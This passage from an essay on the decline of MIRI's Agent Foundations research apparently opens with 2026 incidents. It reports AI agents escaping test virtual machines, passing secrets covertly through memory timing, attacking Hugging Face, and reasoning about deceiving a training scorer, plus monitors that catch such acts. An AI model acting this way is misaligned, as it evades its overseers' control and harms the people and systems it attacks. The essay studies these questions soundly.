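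The second probability is also likely to rise as agents improve. TecnoAndroid reports that in experiments, OpenAI asked agents to break out of stronger virtual machines, and they succeeded. In another experiment, agents with no network connection passed secrets to each other through the timing of the computer's memory. OpenAI can fix each weakness it finds this way, but it concedes that models can find flaws in even the most secure test environments.

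The more capable an agent is, the more its safety case has to rest on the claim that it won't try to escape. At present the evidence for that claim comes mainly from observing the agent's behavior, and an agent that wanted to escape could behave well while people were watching. MIRI's argument is strongest here, because a theory that explained why an agent trained in a certain way would not want to escape could support the claim directly.

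A safety case might not need a general theory of agency, however, if researchers could find an agent's motives by examining its network. OpenAI has signed agreements with four outside evaluators, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Goodfire, will analyse models during training. Another, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this.

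### Do the early failures show that people need the theory?

Dewey predicted that early failures would help show whether alignment needed more theory. The failures of 2026 have been informative in other ways, but they don't yet answer that question. An engineer can attribute the July attack to the rewards used in training, to missing safeguards, or to ignorance of what motives training produces. OpenAI has a fix for each of the first two, and the third becomes the better explanation only if those fixes keep failing.

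Both sides can cite the September incident. A model again used a gap in its restrictions, two months after OpenAI had begun strengthening them. The Insider reports that the company's new monitor caught it this time. In July, OpenAI noticed nothing until six days after the attack on Hugging Face had ended. OpenAI got better at detecting misbehaviour, but there is less sign that it got better at building agents that behave well, though two months is a short time to judge new training methods.

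OpenAI rates the remaining risk as serious. It says that today's models make loss of control possible, that future incidents may not resemble this one, and that it expects to pause training again. California has sued the company, alleging 80 incidents of loss of control. Even if that figure is right, we can't calculate a failure rate without knowing how many tasks agents completed safely.

All of these systems were still weak enough for people to stop. Hugging Face cut off the agents' access on 13 July, and OpenAI later shut down the model behind most of the attack and locked away its weights. The agents wrote openly in their chains of thought about deceiving the scorer, and OpenAI found little evidence that they tried to deceive human reviewers. This made the investigation much easier, because engineers could read what had gone wrong and design repairs. They would have no such record from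 a superhuman agent that hid its reasoning, and nothing in 2026 tested whether they could make such an agent safe.

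## Why did the agenda decline after 2020?

When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, MIRI no longer had a team working on its 2014 agenda. Scott Garrabrant, Abram Demski and the other Agent Foundations researchers had left two years earlier, and MIRI was putting most of its effort into persuading governments to halt the race to superhuman AI. The failure MIRI announced in December 2020 was that of a different project, so it does not show that the 2014 agenda failed.

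### The project that failed

MIRI has changed course several times. Its chief executive, Malo Bourgon, recalled in January 2024 that MIRI's founders set it up in 2000 to build smarter-than-human AI as fast as possible, because they assumed greater intelligence would bring greater morality. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave up that assumption, and MIRI turned to alignment around 2003. It focused on Agent Foundations from 2013, and on more engineering-heavy research from 2017 to 2020.

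The engineering work began alongside the older agenda. In October 2016, MIRI was splitting its research time between the 2014 agenda and Jessica Taylor's machine learning agenda, and it planned to grow to between 13 and 17 researchers (MIRI, 2016). Its senior staff then decided that general AI was more likely to arrive early than they had thought (MIRI, *2017 Updates and Strategy*, 2017). That year MIRI started exploring new directions while continuing the old one (MIRI, 2017). It also hired at least five research staff, including Demski and Sam Eisenstat (MIRI, *2017 in Review*, 2018), so the theoretical work was not yet declining.

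*2018 Update* (Soares, 2018) described MIRI's new work, which aimed to replace gradient descent, the usual way of training neural networks, with a method of optimization that people could understand and direct from the start. The researchers built software to test their intuitions, much of it in the programming language Haskell. They didn't expect it to classify pictures of cats soon. One attraction was that good engineers could contribute, whereas the older agenda needed a "relatively atypical" kind of mathematician.

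MIRI kept most of its results secret. Soares worried that a better theory might help companies build powerful AI as well as align it, and he couldn't tell which kind of theory he would find. It might resemble interval arithmetic, in which a computer stores a lower and an upper bound instead of a single number. For example, if a square room is between 1.9 and 2.1 metres wide, its floor area is between 3.61 and 4.41 square metres. This makes a calculation more trustworthy but no faster, so publishing such a method would be safe. Or the theory might resemble probability theory, which isn't enough by itself to make a computer recognise a cat but was central to the discovery of modern machine learning.

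In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (December 2020), Soares wrote that the attempt to find new foundations had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main effort. He didn't know whether the team had carried it out badly, the subject was too difficult, or the underlying theory was wrong. Some staff left, while others tried to rescue the work.

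Soares did not apply this verdict to the 2014 agenda. In the same post, MIRI named two pieces of theory as its most interesting public work of the year. MIRI's later judgements on the agenda itself were about time:

| Date | What MIRI was judging | Its verdict |
|---|---|---|
| December 2020 | The search for new foundations, begun in 2017 | "Largely failed", partly because it was moving too slowly |
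| January 2024 | Alignment research everywhere | Very unlikely to progress quickly enough to prevent human extinction |
| June 2024 | Agent Foundations | Soares and Yudkowsky increasingly doubted that it would yield significant results in time |
| December 2024 | MIRI's alignment research and the wider field's | "Far too slowly to prevent disaster" |

The two programmes were still related. Soares had written in 2018 that people who weren't excited by logical inductors or functional decision theory probably wouldn't be excited by the new work either. If the engineering failed because the theory behind it was wrong, that would be evidence against the older agenda too. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, because MIRI has not published the technical details they would need to choose between Soares's three explanations.

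Secrecy may have contributed to the decline. Soares had expected it to speed up research, because his colleagues had been avoiding ideas that might turn out to be dangerous. He also expected MIRI to lose recruits, donors and useful criticism because of it. Demski (2024), in *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, wrote that secret research lacks the feedback that public research gets, and that he thought this slowed it significantly. He recalled that people at MIRI assumed "something would happen" if the researchers came up with a good enough idea, but it was never clear to him what.

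### Five problems in five years

MIRI had set a rough standard for progress on the older agenda. In 2015, Soares named five open problems and said he would be thrilled by serious progress on any of them within five years. In another public Q&A in 2016, he said that logical induction, a method Garrabrant had since devised for assigning probabilities to unproved statements, was serious progress on two of the five and maybe three.

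By that standard, the agenda succeeded about four years early. But Soares was judging his own hope, and nobody had said what would count as serious. The outside reviewer who praised logical induction so highly in 2017 offers some independent support, at least for that result. The other problems moved less:

| Soares's problem | Progress by 2020 | What was still missing in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning well under logical uncertainty | Logical induction | A practical method with guarantees before the distant long run |
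| Finding the best decision, given a model of the world and a goal | Functional decision theory, which people can apply by hand in simple cases | A satisfactory definition of what would follow if the agent's procedure returned a different output |
| Learning from inside the world | Reflective oracles, and early work on worlds too big to model | Agents of this kind that a computer can run |
| Identifying what a goal refers to in a realistic model | Clearer statements of the problem | Any general solution |
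| Reasoning about smarter reasoners | Logical inductors' trust in their own later beliefs | Theorems about self-modification with realistic assumptions |

Soares reported in 2018 that he had stumbled on a solution to the original version of the tiling problem, which concerns agents that approve successors like themselves. He promised a paper soon, or at least eventually. In 2025, Demski and his colleagues were still trying to remove unrealistic assumptions from their own tiling theorems.

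The forecast was a poor guide to when the theory would be finished. At a steady two or three problems a year, MIRI would have been done by 2018. But according to Bourgon, the progress behind that rate came from one idea, which Garrabrant had on his walk to work. Progress that depends on rare insights from a few unusual mathematicians is hard to predict from one good year, and even harder to speed up by spending more. Serious progress on some of the problems also falls well short of the theory that the foundations-first claim requires.

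### Was there too little time?

MIRI's main explanation is that the work could not be finished before somebody built superhuman AI. When the Agent Foundations team left, MIRI (2024) praised its "stellar work" and said that rapid advances in AI had made Soares and Yudkowsky doubt that such research would produce useful results soon enough.

This explanation is well supported, because people at MIRI had said beforehand what would make them stop. In the 2016 discussion, Tsvi Benson-Tilsen, a co-author of the logical induction paper, said he would probably do something else if MIRI's research was going too slowly, academia and industry looked too hard to steer towards aligned AI, and little time remained before AI changed everything. MIRI later came to believe something very close to all three.

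In autumn 2023, MIRI polled most of its researchers about when they expected general AI. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one researcher answering 52. If a theory of agency needed another 20 years, most of these forecasts had general AI arriving first, even if the research went as well as it ever had. The releases of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had made some of the researchers more pessimistic, because they saw the models as evidence that people could build dangerous AI with few or no new ideas about algorithms.

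That also affected what kind of theory would be useful. Soares had noted in 2018 that if deep learning was already close to general AI, most of the value of MIRI's work would have to come from applying it directly to deep learning systems. The 2014 agenda was not designed for that. It was more likely to matter if AI companies took decades, met obstacles that forced them to rethink their methods, and then had a better-understood alternative available. Language models made that sequence look much less likely, so it is hard to separate the effect of having less time from the effect of expecting a different kind of system.

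Critics think MIRI learned too little from this change. One of them, discussing a fundraising appeal by MIRI (2025), quoted Clara Collier's *Asterisk* review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. Collier pointed out that modern systems are completely different from the hand-coded ones Yudkowsky imagined in 2008, and that he had admitted he was wrong to be so sceptical of neural networks. Yet she wrote that "nothing about the core MIRI story has changed", and she thought that training on human writing might even count against it.

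Duncan Sabien, who works at MIRI, replied that the choice between neural networks and hand-coded AI had never been crucial to Yudkowsky's argument. According to Sabien, Yudkowsky thinks any system capable enough to end all wars or take people to the stars will be extremely hard to make safe, and that trained networks make this worse because nobody understands them. Sabien compared it to a game against Stockfish, a chess program far stronger than any human, where a spectator may be wrong about every move and still be right that Stockfish will win.

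Sabien's reply is a reasonable defence of MIRI's warning, which can apply to any architecture. It doesn't defend the research programme, because engineers need a theory that applies to the machine they are building. Sabien himself allows an exception where one architecture "might make reliable alignment possible at all", and MIRI had been looking for such an architecture since 2017. Its mistake about which systems would come first therefore mattered a good deal for the usefulness of its research, whether or not it affected the danger.

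Another commenter objected that Sabien had switched between the modest claim that advanced AI will be hard to make safe and the much bolder claim that it will almost certainly kill everyone. The commenter argued that to support the bolder claim, MIRI has to discuss how real AI systems work. Sabien denied any conflict and answered that models were already deceiving people and exploiting flawed measures of success, as MIRI had predicted.

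### Was there too little money?

A lack of money does not explain why MIRI stopped. Its highest spending between 2019 and 2024 was $7.7 million in 2020, when its team was largest. Open Philanthropy alone gave it $4.38 million that year. MIRI didn't hold a winter fundraiser, partly because it had no settled plans for donors to fund. By 2022, spending had fallen 30% to $5.4 million, after MIRI changed its mind about the 2017 research and made cuts.

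In December 2024, six months after the theorists had left, MIRI expected to end the year with $16 million in reserve, enough to operate for just over two years (MIRI, 2024). It could therefore have kept a small team of mathematicians if its leaders had wanted to, although these figures cover the whole organisation and don't show what the agenda cost.

Recruitment is a slightly better explanation. At the end of 2017, MIRI aimed to hire ten researchers over the next two years, and a year later it had hired two. But by then it was looking mainly for engineers. In 2021 and 2022 the Agent Foundations team stayed the same size because MIRI made no effort to expand it. MIRI also helped set up a shared office for other AI safety groups, such as Redwood Research, and often encouraged engineers who didn't fit its own narrow requirements to apply there. Some people who might have joined MIRI presumably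 went into empirical work this way.

Funding matters much more to what happened afterwards. When Demski wrote about leaving, he had been out of work for over a month and had no grant. He had spent much of the first half of 2024 dealing with MIRI's decision and then applying for money and jobs. He set up a page for monthly donations from readers. One promptly signed up for $500, but another pointed out that to earn a salary this way, he would need hundreds of supporters at the top level he had first offered.

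Others set up the Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) to apply for money on behalf of several of the former staff. Commenters on MIRI's announcement (2024) reported that AFFINE received only relatively small amounts from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, a charitable funder of work on AI risk. One said the biggest remaining problem was that this research had no institution to host it.

MIRI itself had no trouble raising money. In December 2025 it launched its first fundraiser in six years, for work on communications and policy (MIRI, 2025). It raised $3.4 million, including $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, then gave $10 million and an anonymous donor gave $2.9 million, which roughly tripled MIRI's reserves, according to *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (MIRI, 2026). Donors were clearly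 willing to support MIRI's view of the danger, but much less willing to support the mathematics it had once offered as the remedy.

### Why not keep the theorists for after a halt?

MIRI's turn to politics came too late to have started the decline. MIRI began cutting its alignment research in late 2020 but didn't turn to public communication and policy until 2023. Its leaders were encouraged that year by how seriously people took the risk of extinction. At a forum Bourgon attended, the leader of the US Senate opened by asking the guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to an AI catastrophe. MIRI explained in its *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) that it had lost hope of solving alignment in time and had become more hopeful about an international agreement to stop.

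One MIRI researcher, Lisa Thiergart, disagreed publicly in a footnote to the January 2024 strategy. She argued that research was what MIRI did best in the longer run, and that MIRI could use its experience with Agent Foundations to build theoretical frameworks for regulators.

Other critics found the decision hard to reconcile with MIRI's own goals. If governments did halt AI development for decades, time would no longer be short, and somebody would have to use those decades to work out how to build AI safely. A commenter on the June 2024 newsletter asked why MIRI wouldn't at least act as a legal home for the theorists while they raised their own money, an option MIRI had already considered and rejected.

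A MIRI employee replied that the organisation still sponsored some alignment research and expected to sponsor more, but that its leaders didn't have "enough aggregate hope in Agent Foundations in particular" to keep supporting it. The employee was personally glad that the research existed. This reply is the best evidence that lack of time was not the whole explanation, because somebody who thought the theory was on the right track but late would want it to continue in case a halt succeeded.

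Soares and Yudkowsky have a further reason, which partly answers the critics. Both believe that people should not try to align superhuman AI at their present level of intelligence. They would rather people found ways to make humans smarter, for instance by running copies of human minds on computers, and left alignment to those smarter humans. On this view, present-day theorists could contribute little even with decades to spare. The commenter had anticipated this argument and replied that the smarter humans would presumably still want as much earlier work as possible to start from.

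There were also practical arguments for separating. One person had drafted an open letter against the decision but changed their mind after talking to the team. They concluded that the researchers would be better off in an organisation that believed in them, where they could set their own agenda and control their own budget. Somebody else thought the theorists might find it easier to get grants from people who disliked MIRI's politics. AFFINE received only small sums, so this seems to have been too optimistic, at least at first.

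### Who carried on?

The work continued in scattered form. Demski still works on tiling, and the 2025 theorems about when an agent trusts its later versions came out of this programme. After his experience at MIRI, he decided to do more of his research in public and began opening some of his research calls to anyone. MIRI still does a small amount of alignment research in house.

Garrabrant's main contribution in 2020 was a mathematical framework called Cartesian frames. The usual model of an agent starts with a fixed boundary, with actions going out and observations coming in. A Cartesian frame is instead a table with a row for each thing the agent could do, a column for each way everything else could be, and the resulting world in each cell. Researchers can draw several tables for the same situation, such as one where a company is the agent and another where only its purchasing department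 is, with the rest of the company moved to the columns. This let Garrabrant study how an agent relates to its parts without deciding in advance where the agent ends, which is one of the difficulties for any agent that is part of its world.

Vanessa Kosoy, the mathematician who ranks theories by the guarantees they give, has a learning-theoretic agenda that aims at proofs about agents that learn. In 2020 she and Alex Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism, a way of reasoning when the true environment may not be among the agent's hypotheses. An ordinary hypothesis has to assign a probability to everything the agent might see. An infra-Bayesian hypothesis can leave some of it open, by allowing a whole set $C$ of probability distributions. In the simplest case, the agent chooses the action whose expected value is best in the worst case:

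$$\max_a \; \min_{p \in C} \; \mathbb{E}_p[\,u(a)\,]$$

where $u(a)$ is the value of what happens if it takes action $a$. Suppose a machine pays $10 with a probability somewhere between 30% and 60%, and the agent can either play it or accept $4. Playing is worth between $3 and $6. The worst case is $3, so the agent takes the $4, whereas an agent that treated every probability in the range as equally likely would expect $4.50 and play. The advantage of the cautious rule is that its guarantee holds even if the payouts follow a pattern too complicated for the agent to represent, as long as the probability stays within the range. This is a direct response to the problem that an embedded agent is smaller than its world. The cost is that the agent may turn down good opportunities.

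John Wentworth, who hopes for a theory that covers every agent, works on abstraction. He suspects that very different minds would summarise the world in much the same way, because some summaries carry nearly all the information that matters at a distance. A person and an AI might both keep track of the pressure in a balloon and ignore the individual molecules. If he is right, a trained network may contain concepts close to human ones, and a builder might be able to specify a goal in terms of them. That would help with the fourth of Soares's problems, which has seen the least progress. Nobody has yet shown that this approach works for concepts such as harm or consent.

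The Alignment Research Center, which Paul Christiano founded in 2021, works on a different kind of theory, one that starts from a trained network and needs no account of how an ideal agent would reason. Its theorists look for formal explanations of what the network does, hoping to estimate the probability of behaviour too rare to appear in tests. If a model did something disastrous on one input in a billion, a million random tests would have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing it. A good explanation of the network might reveal the danger even if no test triggered it.

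Public money has also begun to reach theorists. In 2025 AISI, the British institute that wants a theory of training, launched the Alignment Project, a fund with an initial £15 million. That is more than twice MIRI's total spending in its most expensive year. The fund covers experiments as well as theory, but invites proposals from fields such as computational complexity and game theory. People who want mathematical reasons to trust an AI may therefore have more money available than in 2014, though much of the new work concerns trained networks and how training shapes them.

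### What MIRI's leaders concluded

The agenda's decline doesn't refute the foundations-first claim, just as researchers who stop looking for a vaccine haven't shown that people can do without one. MIRI's loss of hope is evidence only about how hard the theory is to find.

The decline would count against the claim if MIRI's researchers had left because something else worked better. Christiano did move from MIRI's approach to machine learning years earlier, which is some evidence against the claim. But Soares wrote in 2020 that losing confidence in his own project had not made him any less pessimistic about other people's. MIRI's leaders gave up on both theory and the alternatives, so their decision isn't evidence of which is more promising.

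They did change the advice they drew from the claim. In 2014 they reasoned that anyone building a superhuman agent would need the theory, so they set out to develop it. By 2024 they reasoned that nobody would understand enough in time, so nobody should build one. They want governments to prohibit the work, or at least gain the legal and technical means to stop it later. MIRI's planned budget for 2026 was $8 million, including $2.3 million for research, largely on how governments could monitor and enforce such a halt. Its governance team had six papers accepted for a single workshop that summer, according to MIRI's *Announcing* (2026).

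MIRI has also become less specific about what is missing. The 2014 agenda listed the problems in reasoning and decision-making that researchers had to solve. MIRI now wants a halt to last until people's understanding of "relevant phenomena has drastically changed", and Soares and Yudkowsky's book opposes any superintelligence built on "anything remotely like the present understanding of AI". A theory of agency might satisfy that demand, but so might a detailed account of how training gives a network its motives. The newer claim is easier to defend because it doesn't depend on MIRI having picked the right problems, but it is harder to test because it doesn't specify what a builder would have to know before going ahead.
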